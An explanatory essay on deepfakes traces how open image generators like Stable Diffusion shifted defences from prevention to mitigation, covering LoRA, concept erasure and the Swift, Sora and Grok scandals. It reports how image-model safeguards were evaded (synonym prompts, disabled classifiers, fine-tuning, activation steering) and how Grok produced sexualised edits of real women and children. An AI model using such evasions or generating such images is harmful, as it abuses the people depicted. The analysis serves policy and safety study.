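# Deepfakes after open image generators: what happened when prevention gave way to mitigation

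## Synthetic media and the difference between prevention and mitigation

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a machine-learning model has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows an identifiable person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The word comes from the username of a Reddit member who began posting pornographic videos in late 2017, with the performers' faces replaced by those of famous actresses using software. Plenty of synthetic media is harmless. Film studios use it in post-production, and people who lose their speech to ALS can still speak in a copy of their own voice.

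Governments and technology firms have two ways of dealing with harmful synthetic media. Prevention means stopping people from obtaining or using a harmful capability, for example by keeping a model on the developer's own servers or making it refuse requests for nude pictures of real people. Mitigation means reducing the harm once people have the capability, for example by taking fakes down, labeling them as fakes or prosecuting whoever spreads them. Until 2022, the makers of the best image generators relied heavily on prevention. Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone could download, came out that year, and much of the effort since has gone into mitigation.

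### How the fakes are made

Face-swapping, the technique behind the first deepfakes, alters an existing video. Usually, one neural network learns to compress faces into a short description of expression, angle and lighting. Two more networks learn to rebuild a face from that description, one for the performer in the video and one for the target. After training, the software compresses the performer's face in each frame and passes the description to the target's network, which generates the target's face with the performer's expression.

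The networks must be trained on images of the target from every angle the video needs, which makes the work laborious. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, analysed 25 guides and tutorial threads on MrDeepFakes, then the most prominent site for sexual deepfakes (deepfakes that show someone nude or in a sexual act without consent). Users there advised beginners to collect 3,000 to 15,000 images of a single face, in varied expressions and in lighting that suited the video, and then to clean and align them all. The usual programs, DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap, were free but so awkward to use that half of the threads in the relevant sections were about troubleshooting. One moderator recommended a graphics card with at least 11 or 12 gigabytes of memory. People without the skill or the hardware hired someone else, and in the few dozen posts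 that included a price, sellers asked an average of $87.50 for a custom video.

Diffusion generators work differently and require much less from the user, who types a sentence and waits a few seconds. In *Text-to-image AI*, an article for The Conversation, Farid (2022) explains that developers take a huge set of captioned images, corrupt each one step by step until only visual noise remains, and train a network to reverse the corruption. After hundreds of millions of repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and produce a coherent picture that fits a caption. Farid contrasts this with the older generative adversarial network, in which one network adjusts its images until a second network can't tell them from real ones. That method produces an image of a general category, such as a face, while a diffusion generator can combine particular people, objects and actions in a scene the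 user describes.

An image generator can often draw a film star from her name alone, because its training images include many captioned pictures of her. Those images probably include none of a private person, so users have to supply photographs. Users can give the model one photograph and let it repaint part of it, which is how a nudification tool (an app, site or model that turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual deepfake) can work from a single picture. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of photographs until it can draw that person when prompted. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of model variants shared on public hosting sites, uses the term "deepfake models" only for variants that explicitly target identifiable individuals.

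Face-swapping has become easier too. Han and colleagues counted 17 software repositories that needed little data among the 141 that MrDeepFakes members had linked to. The makers of some claimed that one facial image was enough. Members found the results good for simple videos but poor for complicated ones. High-quality video therefore still requires a large collection of photos, but that requirement no longer protects a private person against a crude fake.

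A trained model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which can be stored in a file. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into a picture. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer sees each request and can refuse it, cancel the user's account or quickly tighten the rules. With an open model, people can download the weights and run or alter them outside the developer's control. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, notes that users can often easily remove the safeguards a developer attaches to an open model, and can also fine-tune the model on harmful material. Ordinary open software has the same weakness. Roop, a one-click face-swapping program, came with controls against sexual output, but seven of the nine modified versions that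 Han and colleagues traced on the forum bypassed them.

### Deepfakes before 2022

Forged sexual pictures are much older than deepfake software. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) trace them from darkroom composites through Photoshop to generative models, each requiring less labour than the last. The deepfake community began on Reddit, and Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates its forum, r/deepfakes, to 2 November 2017. Vice reported that by mid-January 2018 people in deepfake forums had built FakeApp, a user-friendly program that did the face-swapping for them.

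On 7 February 2018 Reddit published a separate rule against involuntary pornography, in a statement that Vice reproduced, and closed its deepfakes forum. The Week's news report *Deepfakes* put the forum's subscribers at more than 91,000 and noted that Twitter, Gfycat and Pornhub had introduced their own bans in the preceding week. MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the forum closed.

Reddit's ban on r/deepfakes led to displacement, the movement of harmful activity to another place after one closes. Discussion shrank, but the ban did not visibly limit later growth in the videos. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the forum on MrDeepFakes averaged about 725 posts a month from the start of 2020 to August 2021, roughly 9.5 per cent of the number on r/deepfakes in its busiest month. This comparison may overstate the lasting decline in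 discussion, because the peak came in the first excitement, and it reveals little about the number of videos. According to Han and colleagues, the site grew rapidly from 2021 and by November 2023 held some 43,000 videos with over 1.5 billion views. It shut down in May 2025, when a service provider dropped it. Timmerman and colleagues also note a side effect of the ban. Reddit had removed the technical help along with the pornography, and both moved to the same private site, so newcomers with software questions now arrived at a marketplace for sexual deepfakes.

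The victims in this period were mostly famous women, partly because films and interviews supply thousands of usable frames. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often on MrDeepFakes and found that 95.3 per cent were women and most worked as actors or musicians. The site's rules allowed only celebrities with a minimum number of social media followers, yet 271 of these people fell far short of that minimum. They included 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no following, who appeared in more than 300 videos.

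"Mostly celebrities" therefore needs a qualification, because people made deepfakes of private individuals from the beginning. Vice recounts that Reddit users shared fakes of their high-school girlfriends. MIT Technology Review (2020) describes easily accessible apps that could "strip" any photographed woman about a year after the Reddit forum came to light. Ofcom cites a 2020 analysis by Sensity, a detection company, which found that people had used bots on the messaging service Telegram to make more than 100,000 fake nude images, most of them of women. The abuse of private people predated open generators and already had customers when they arrived.

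### The chain from model to redress

Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends on where it acts in a sequence of causes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the sequence into five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, a user puts it to harmful use, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. The paper calls measures "capability-modifying" if they change what developers build or who can get it, and "adaptation" if they take the capability as given. These categories closely match prevention and mitigation, although in climate policy "mitigation" means cutting emissions at the source. For deepfakes, it helps to use six steps, with distribution and redress as separate ones: a model is built, someone gets access, that person makes a fake, the fake spreads, it deceives or humiliates, and the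 victim seeks redress.

Suppose Ruth is a bookkeeper at a small firm. A former colleague with a grudge has one photograph of her, from the staff page of the firm's website.

A company that trains an image generator can try to prevent misuse before releasing it. It could leave nude pictures out of the training data, so that the model draws naked bodies badly. It could also pay testers to look for misuse and delay the release if they find it. If the model is open, anyone who can fine-tune it can reverse both measures.

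Next, Ruth's former colleague needs access to a model. If the model is closed, the company can turn him away or cancel his account. If it is open, he can still be hindered at control points, the intermediaries that can refuse to serve him: the site that hosts model files, the app store, the payment firm, and the company that rents out processors. Google used one such control point in May 2022, when it banned the training of deepfakes on Colab, a service that lends out computing power, partly for free. Members of MrDeepFakes soon found that they could keep using the banned program by copying it under a new name, though reports of interruptions continued. Han and colleagues concluded, on anecdotal evidence, that such bans do not end the abuse but do make it harder, perhaps enough to deter people with less money or skill, who may well include Ruth's former colleague.

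When someone tries to make a deepfake on a closed service, a prompt filter can reject the request, and an output filter can inspect the result and withhold it. On the person's own computer, there may be neither filter. Criminal law can still deter them, at least where making such a picture is an offence. Courts punish afterwards, but Bernardi and colleagues observe that the deterrent effect of a penalty comes before the act. The law counts as mitigation because the person has the tool either way. Watermarks and provenance records are also forms of mitigation. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture that software can read to identify its origin, and a provenance record is signed data attached to the file that describes how it was made. Developers have to build these in early, but they don't stop anyone from making a fake, and they are useful only if someone checks for them later.

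He posts the picture in a group chat and uploads it to a forum. Platforms can now take reports from users, suspend him, or compare the upload with a database of perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed so that near-identical images get near-identical codes. The comparison works only if somebody has already added this picture's hash to the database, and Ruth does not yet know that the picture exists. A forum set up for sexual deepfakes will not check its uploads.

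Her colleagues see the deepfake. Some realise at once that it is fake, but that makes little difference to her. The harm could have begun before it spread, since Ofcom points out that the threat to share a deepfake is sometimes enough to frighten or extort. She can now only seek redress, by having the copies she can find removed, complaining to the police, claiming damages and getting support from people who know how to help. Ofcom describes the emotional and reputational harm as lifelong, even after the content has gone from the internet.

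Ruth's case makes prevention look plainly better, and Ofcom agrees that stopping a fake at its creation is considerably more efficient than searching for it once it circulates. But Bernardi and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on prevention alone, partly because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. The computing for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government would have to watch more developers. Some of them will release models without safeguards, and others will lose control of their weights through leaks or theft. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, since it is hard for a filter to distinguish a satirist's request from a bully's. Finally, one capable open model can undo prevention for everyone able to run it, whereas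 mitigation succeeds or fails one case at a time.

### Four harms

A defence that works against one kind of deepfake can be useless against another, because deepfakes cause harm in different ways. Ofcom sorts them by purpose into those that demean, those that defraud and those that disinform. The first group includes deepfakes of both adults and children, which call for different defences, so four categories are more useful than three.

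Sexual deepfakes of adults can cause harm without deceiving anyone. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which viewers often knew that a video was fake and did not care, and the victims' trauma, lost reputation and financial loss did not depend on how realistic it looked. Labelling the picture as AI-generated therefore does almost nothing for Ruth. Detection software helps her only where a platform uses it to decide what to remove, and even then it may recognise a synthetic image but cannot determine whether the woman in it consented.

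Synthetic child abuse imagery is AI-generated or AI-altered sexual imagery of children, whether or not it shows a real child. Consent and satire are irrelevant, so a developer or platform can try to block all of it without weighing anybody's intentions. Platforms already share hash databases that catch copies of known abuse images, but a newly generated image has no entry until someone finds it and adds one.

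Impersonation fraud works only if the victim believes the fake, often for no longer than a phone call. Ofcom mentions a finance worker at a multinational firm who transferred £20 million after a video call with deepfaked participants. Removing a deepfake doesn't help once the money has gone, and fraudsters won't label their own fakes. Checks outside the conversation can help, though they would not help Ruth. For example, the victim can call back on a number they already have, or a bank can hold an unusual payment.

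Political deception also depends on being believed, but by many people and often before a fixed date. In Slovakia in 2023, a fabricated recording in which the politician Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss rigging the election spread only hours before voting. Quick public corrections, provenance records on genuine footage and visible labels can work here in a way that they cannot for sexual deepfakes. Prosecution usually comes after the vote, and bans risk restricting parody and ordinary political speech. Labels and provenance records also have a drawback, which Ofcom lists among the limits of such marking in general. Once audiences expect to see the marks, they may doubt genuine footage that lacks them. Anyone whom the footage shows in a bad light, including a politician, can then dismiss it as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

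Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A sexual deepfake of a woman standing for office may be meant to sway voters, and a prompt correction may prevent that. Ofcom notes that the deepfake can still damage her reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

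## How open image generators overtook access restrictions

In the spring of 2022, the best image generators belonged to companies that decided who could use them. Google Research presented Imagen in May, claiming an "unprecedented degree of photorealism" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces*, 2022), but did not release it to the public. OpenAI admitted people to DALL-E 2 a few at a time and limited what they could create with it. In August, a little-known start-up, Stability AI, published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. People could then avoid OpenAI's restrictions by using Stable Diffusion instead.

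### April to September 2022

OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2 in April 2022, starting with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). On 18 May, the company announced that it would admit up to 1,000 more people a week (Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). Users had made over 3 million images by then, and OpenAI had asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged images as violations and deactivated the accounts.

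In June OpenAI relaxed its rule on faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reported that testers could share realistic faces of people who did not exist, because OpenAI believed it could block attempts to draw public figures. The same article wrongly converted Jang's percentages into about 450 violations in three million images. The percentages covered only images that people had downloaded or shared, so they cannot be used to count violations among all three million.

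On 20 July 2022, OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waitlist to use DALL-E 2 (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). The service still rejected uploaded pictures that contained realistic faces, and attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. Ruth's former colleague could have joined the waitlist that summer, but DALL-E 2 would have rejected her staff photograph.

Stability AI also began with a limited release. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that just over a thousand researchers had received the model the week before, and that it lacked DALL-E 2's filters against public figures. Within days somebody leaked it on the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic images, including nudes of celebrities. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022)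 confirms that the official release followed on 22 August. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The MrDeepFakes moderator had recommended much more for face-swapping.

OpenAI relaxed its rules twice more in September. Around the 20th, it began accepting uploaded photographs of real faces. On the 28th, it removed the waitlist (Silicon Republic, *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist*, 2022). More than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E by then.

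In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, a critical essay from the same year, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew date the DALL-E 2 paper to 13 April and put the lag between the closed model and the open one at less than five months. The open release came on 22 August, 131 days (about 4.3 months) after OpenAI first demonstrated its model. The general public got access to the open model first, because Stability AI published its weights 37 days before OpenAI dropped its waitlist. Casper and colleagues mention that Hugging Face, the site hosting the weights, planned to approve users individually, but the leak had already made that pointless. These figures describe one pair of models in one year, and they depend on the two being roughly equal in quality.

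### What OpenAI restricted, and what survives a download

OpenAI filtered the training data, the users' prompts and the finished images, and it could close the account of anyone who broke the rules.

OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's data before training began. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that staff collected a few hundred examples of violent and sexual images, along with acceptable ones, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. They improved the classifiers by having people label the images that were hardest to classify. Then they ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of images, with a threshold strict enough to catch nearly everything objectionable. This removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI preferred to remove too much because it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget something.

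OpenAI tested the filter by training two copies of an earlier generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material, but it drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6. OpenAI suspected this was partly because the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often. Engineers corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image the filter had made rarer. If another classifier put the chance that an image came from the unfiltered set at 80 per cent, and from the filtered set at 20, the image received a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as though it appeared four times. With these weights, both words returned to within about 1 per cent of their original frequency.

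A prompt filter can block the names of politicians or sexual terms, but it fails when innocent words describe a forbidden picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that testers got past a block on the word "blood" by asking for "red liquid". Developers therefore add output classifiers to check the finished image, but these also miss some forbidden pictures. OpenAI's first classifier caught 1.6 per cent of a set of 64 difficult images, many of them objectionable only in one small area. It caught 78.1 per cent after engineers cleaned its training labels, trained it on harmless pictures with small offensive patches pasted in, and made it check several parts of each image. On another test set, the improved classifier still wrongly flagged about a tenth of the acceptable images.

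The combination seems to have worked on DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues, who are harsh critics of OpenAI, knew of no clear case of anyone getting it to produce particularly offensive content. They had seen posts from Reddit users who tried to make pornography, failed and often lost their accounts. This evidence is anecdotal, but a widely known way around the filters would probably have been posted on the same forums.

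Once users hold the weights, they can run the model without either kind of filter, and they have no account to lose. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with an output classifier on by default, and users saw a black square in place of any picture it flagged (Boykis, 2022). But users could turn the classifier off, and the company noted in its release post that they could readily adjust it. The model's licence banned unlawful and exploitative uses, but the ban is useful only if someone finds out who broke it.

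Filtering the training data affects the model's weights themselves, so the restriction comes with every downloaded copy and there is no separate program to turn off. Stable Diffusion's training data was not thoroughly filtered in this way until the second version.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In late November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company had used an automated detector to remove adult content from the training images. The detector's cut-off was strict, at only 0.1 on its scale of how likely an image was to be unsafe, according to Hugging Face's copy of the technical description, *Stable Diffusion 2.1 base*.

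Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, using NSFW ("not safe for work") to mean sexual content. The message is quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. A model that has learned to draw both children and sex can combine them. The company could not filter what people generated on their own computers, so it had to leave one of the two out of the training data.

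Users also found version 2.0 worse at drawing celebrities and imitating particular artists, but the filter did not cause this. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that Mostaque attributed it to a change in how the model encodes text. Version 1 used a text encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on data full of famous people and artists. Version 2.0 used one from LAION, which also supplied the training images, and LAION's data contained far fewer of both. Only the loss of sexual content therefore counts as a test of filtering.

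Many users were furious and accused the company of censorship. In *NSFW Filtering*, on Hugging Face, R2P2 warned others not to move to version 2 if they wanted to keep making adult art. One community project planned to raise money for models with no restrictions. Others were unworried. Creative Bloq quotes someone assuring users that they would soon be able to make naked pictures of their favourite celebrity again. In *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work*, Whiddington (2022) quotes a Reddit user who thought everyone would benefit, because the company would have fewer legal problems and the community would "add back what we want". These are the opinions of a few enthusiasts, and they do not show how many people stayed with version 1.

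Within weeks, Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter to discard fewer harmless images, while still removing adult content, and fine-tuned version 2.0 on the larger set. Users could fine-tune the model in the same way to restore sexual content, as Mostaque had already told his critics.

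Version 2.0 is an imperfect test, because anyone who disliked it could keep using version 1, which Stability AI could not recall. If version 1 had been filtered as strictly when it was released in August, people who wanted sexual images would have had to retrain the model or wait for someone else to do it. That would probably have delayed the abuse rather than prevented it, because retraining soon became cheap.

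### Why it is cheap to restore an ability

Much of the saving came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021 as a way to adapt language models. A layer of a neural network keeps its weights in a grid of numbers, the matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in that grid. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has 1,000,000 parameters. For a correction of rank 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Each contains 8,000 parameters, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent of the original million. Multiplying B by A still produces a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so it can be added to W. But a rank-8 correction can alter the layer's output in only eight independent directions, while full fine-tuning could alter it in as many as 1,000.

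Training software stores several extra values for each number it adjusts, so adjusting 16,000 numbers instead of a million saves a lot of memory. It saves less computation because every training image must still pass through all of W. The finished correction is also a small file. One person can make and share it, and thousands of others can add it to their own copies of the model without training anything.

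Eight directions can be enough because the base model has already learned most of what it needs. A generator trained without nude pictures has still learned how light falls on skin, how people stand and how captions relate to shapes. The developer has already paid for that training, so someone restoring the missing ability has to teach the model only what is missing. The same is true of adding a new face. Casper and colleagues report that users could fine-tune Stable Diffusion on as few as three to five pictures of a specific person, whereas members of MrDeepFakes advised collecting thousands for a face swap.

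Filtering training data is harder than undoing the filter. The developer has to retrain the entire model and accept that it will depict harmless subjects less well, while someone else can reverse the filtering with a few examples and a small correction to the model.

### Erasing concepts from a finished model

A developer could also train on everything and remove the unwanted ability afterwards, which researchers call concept erasure. Some methods adjust the weights that connect the text to the image, so that a prompt naming the concept no longer produces it. Others leave the weights unchanged and suppress the concept while the image is being generated, but anyone who can run the model without that step can bypass them.

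Researchers usually test concept erasure by prompting the edited model and checking whether the concept still appears. The methods do well by that standard. *GrOCE* (2025), for example, reports a balance between erasing concepts and preserving other content in three image generators, using 80 prompts about four cartoon characters, including Snoopy and Pikachu.

However, a model that no longer produces a concept when prompted can still be capable of generating it. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined six erasure methods. The researchers gave the original model pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other, and recorded how its internal activity changed. They then added part of that difference to the erased model's activity during image generation, without changing its weights or the test prompts. Everyday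 objects often reappeared, and nudity returned in roughly half to three-quarters of test images, depending on the method. When the researchers added a random signal of similar size instead, nudity appeared in 6 per cent of images or fewer. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters stayed largely suppressed, so a method's success with a character such as Pikachu is weak evidence that it has removed the model's ability to generate nudity.

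The experiment is a limited guide to misuse. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the added signal came from the original model, so it may have reintroduced the concept instead of revealing a remnant of it. Anyone who has the original model can also use it directly. A more practical problem for open releases is that light fine-tuning can restore what an erasure method suppressed, an earlier finding that they cite. Concept erasure could still add a useful layer of protection to a closed service, whose users cannot retrain the model. In an open model, it requires more effort from the first person who wants the ability back, but very little from anyone who downloads that person's version.

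### Whether competition loosened the closed models

OpenAI was relaxing its own rules over the same months, so openness alone doesn't explain why prevention gave way. Its June decision on realistic faces came two months before Stable Diffusion's open release. OpenAI seems to have intended from the beginning to admit more people and allow more uses as its filters improved.

The role of competition in OpenAI's September changes is harder to judge. OpenAI began accepting uploaded faces four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release and dropped the waitlist about a week later. In an email to users, it credited new techniques for detecting misuse and mentioned requests from filmmakers and from a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to help patients visualise results. The email did not mention rivals, but companies rarely cite competition when they change safety rules. DALL-E certainly had more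 competitors by then. Tsai's *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* quotes a comment that DALL-E had "missed the boat" while Midjourney and Stable Diffusion emerged, though one comment does not reveal OpenAI's motives. Competition may well have hurried the changes, but OpenAI's documents neither confirm this nor rule it out.

The company also kept some restrictions. Uploading Ruth's photograph became possible in September, but the content policy still banned adult images and the filters still enforced it. Later closed models also loosened some restrictions and tightened others. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training images, to gain more data and reduce the bias against drawing women, and added narrower filters for the most graphic material. It also tightened the rules on public figures, who had appeared in about 3,500 images during an early trial, by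 extending its blocklist and adding a classifier to remove pictures of them after generation. Its 2026 model, described in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, still has separate checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the result. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI began to rely less on broad data filters and more on software around the model. That is a reasonable choice for a company that keeps its weights private, but it would leave less protection if those weights leaked.

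Stability AI also relied on what OpenAI had made public. Casper and colleagues blame both companies, because OpenAI proved that such a generator was possible and published many details of how it worked. In its own risk document, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in it. OpenAI had also openly released CLIP, which the first Stable Diffusion used to interpret prompts, more than a year before that model came out.

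Researchers from a group at LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, building on latent diffusion, a method they had published before DALL-E 2 appeared. Casper and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a copycat and report that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as a principal inspiration. Greater secrecy at OpenAI might have usefully delayed Stable Diffusion if it was mainly a copy. It seems more likely, though, that the Munich group would have built it anyway, in which case secrecy would have made little difference and the decision that mattered was Stability AI's choice to publish the weights. DALL-E 2 probably did make it easier to find money for the project.

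### The case for open release

General-purpose image generators are more useful than Casper and colleagues suggested when they doubted that the tools had any fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment. Stability AI argued in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), submitted to the US House of Representatives, that open models let developers build new tools freely and help people who lack the training or money to make pictures in other ways. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew also published a shorter version of the essay, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat*. A reader who replied to it made a similar point about amateur artists who use free alternatives because they cannot afford Photoshop. The reader added that open software is easier to adapt to other languages, and wanted legislation and police work to deal with the abuse.

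The essay also overstates how new the danger was. It lists "nudifying" apps among the older methods that required a lot of data, time or skill, but users of the 2020 Telegram bots needed little more than a photograph. Stable Diffusion made better and much more varied pictures, and people could run it in private.

Stability AI's strongest argument for open models, made in *Stable Safety*, is that they let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Research on concept erasure supports this. Shi and colleagues needed access to the internal activity of both the original and the edited models, and they ran their main experiments on an early version of Stable Diffusion. Outsiders could not have done that with DALL-E 2. A developer could in principle give its weights only to approved researchers, but Stability AI tried this in August 2022 and the model leaked within days.

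A filtered version that could not draw naked people would have offered these benefits too, since amateur artists could have used it and researchers could have inspected it. Stability AI's arguments therefore support publishing the weights better than they support leaving sexual images in the first release's training data. The company filtered those images out three months later, but by then users already had version 1 on their computers.

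## Deepfake scandals from closed commercial generators

After 2022, companies with closed models kept their filters and user accounts. Some of the biggest deepfake scandals of the following years still came from commercial services, including sexual pictures of Taylor Swift in 2024, videos of dead celebrities in 2025, and the mass digital undressing of women on X a few months later.

### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

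In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across X (formerly Twitter). The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account. X then blocked searches for her name for a couple of days.

404 Media, a technology news site, traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, a free generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Designer blocked Swift's name, so members put "singer" in the middle of it. They described sexual scenes using objects, colours and composition instead of sexual terms. OpenAI's testers had got past its block on "blood" in much the same way.

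Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit pictures and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its explicit-content filters. It tightened its prompt filter anyway, and 404 Media found that the known tricks stopped working. The evidence for Designer's role is therefore what the Telegram group's members told one another, and the most-viewed pictures may have come from elsewhere. Days later Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, told US lawmakers that he had found a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards in December and that Microsoft had made him delete a public letter about it. OpenAI replied that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

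Whatever role Designer played in making the pictures, Microsoft could change the tool's filter for all users within days, but the change did not remove the pictures already on X.

### Sora 2 and consent

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, with an app for scrolling through other users' videos. The company tried to build consent into the design. To appear in videos, users recorded a short clip of their face and voice, then chose who could use their likeness. They could also delete any video that included it. The app rejected uploaded photorealistic images of people, so Ruth's former colleague could not have used her staff photograph. She would have had to enrol herself before he could put her in a video.

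OpenAI's rule blocked living public figures who had not enrolled but allowed "historical figures", who cannot enrol or object. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful, and Robin Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. On 16 October, OpenAI paused depictions of King and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to exclude those figures' likenesses. Living people were not fully protected either. On 20 October, OpenAI acknowledged that Sora had reproduced the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so has a commercial interest in such findings, claimed to have bypassed the identity check within a day of the launch.

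Most complaints about Sora concerned mockery and people losing control of their likeness, which are less serious than sexual abuse. OpenAI had at least started by assuming that living people must agree before being depicted. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not apply that assumption to Grok.

### What users asked Grok to do

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own app and website, and X has also built it into its social network since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Its image generator, Grok Imagine, is closed. When xAI launched the tool with a "spicy" setting in August 2025, a reporter at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. xAI therefore had a public warning almost five months before the larger scandal.

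In late December 2025, xAI introduced a feature for altering pictures on X. Users could reply to someone's photograph, tag the Grok account and type what they wanted changed. LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical prompts. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes more extreme pictures, which showed women in violent and humiliating scenes. Users also targeted children.

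The Mexican newspaper El Universal monitored X that January and counted 30 to 60 users a minute asking Grok to put women in bikinis. Pulso SLP's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026) reprints the figure, which excludes requests in private chats, because outsiders cannot count them, and does not show how often Grok produced the picture. Reuters checked that on 2 January and found 102 attempts in ten minutes to have people edited into bikinis. Grok fully carried out at least 21 of them and partly carried out seven more. The best-known estimate of the total, about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

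### A generator inside a social network

With an ordinary generator, someone who makes a deepfake still has to upload it somewhere, and the site may remove it. Grok posted the finished picture as a public reply. If Ruth had put a holiday photograph on X, her former colleague could have made and spread a fake without software, an audience of his own or even a copy of the photograph. He could have typed one sentence beneath it, and the fake would have appeared in the same thread, where her followers could see it.

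The arrangement also removed some of the usual obstacles to getting sexual deepfakes. Someone who wants them from a forum has to find the forum first, whereas people on X saw other users' requests and the results in their feeds and could copy the wording.

In principle, it should also have made prevention easier. X and xAI, which already had the same owner, could see the original photograph, the request, the result and the post, and could have stopped the process at any of those points. The developer of an ordinary closed generator usually can't track a picture after the user saves it.

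The public replies also made the scandal unusually easy to measure, because journalists could watch the requests arrive. Nobody can count what people make with Stable Diffusion at home, so comparisons with Grok probably understate the harm from open models.

### The restrictions, and what Reuters found afterwards

On 2 January, a post from the Grok account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Pulso SLP treats this as an admission by X, but the chatbot generates the account's replies, so the post is poor evidence of what the company knew. On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, a threat to users that did not change the tool.

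X imposed the first real restriction on 9 January, when it limited the Grok account's image functions to paying subscribers. That made users easier to identify, but the separate Grok app still offered the functions for free. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Within the next two days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

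X announced a broader restriction on 14 January. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for paying and non-paying users everywhere. It said it would also stop users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal. Some reports, including Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026), mentioned only the second measure. The worldwide rule was still part of X's policy in November, according to SDP Noticias' *X responde a la polémica por imágenes sexuales de menores*.

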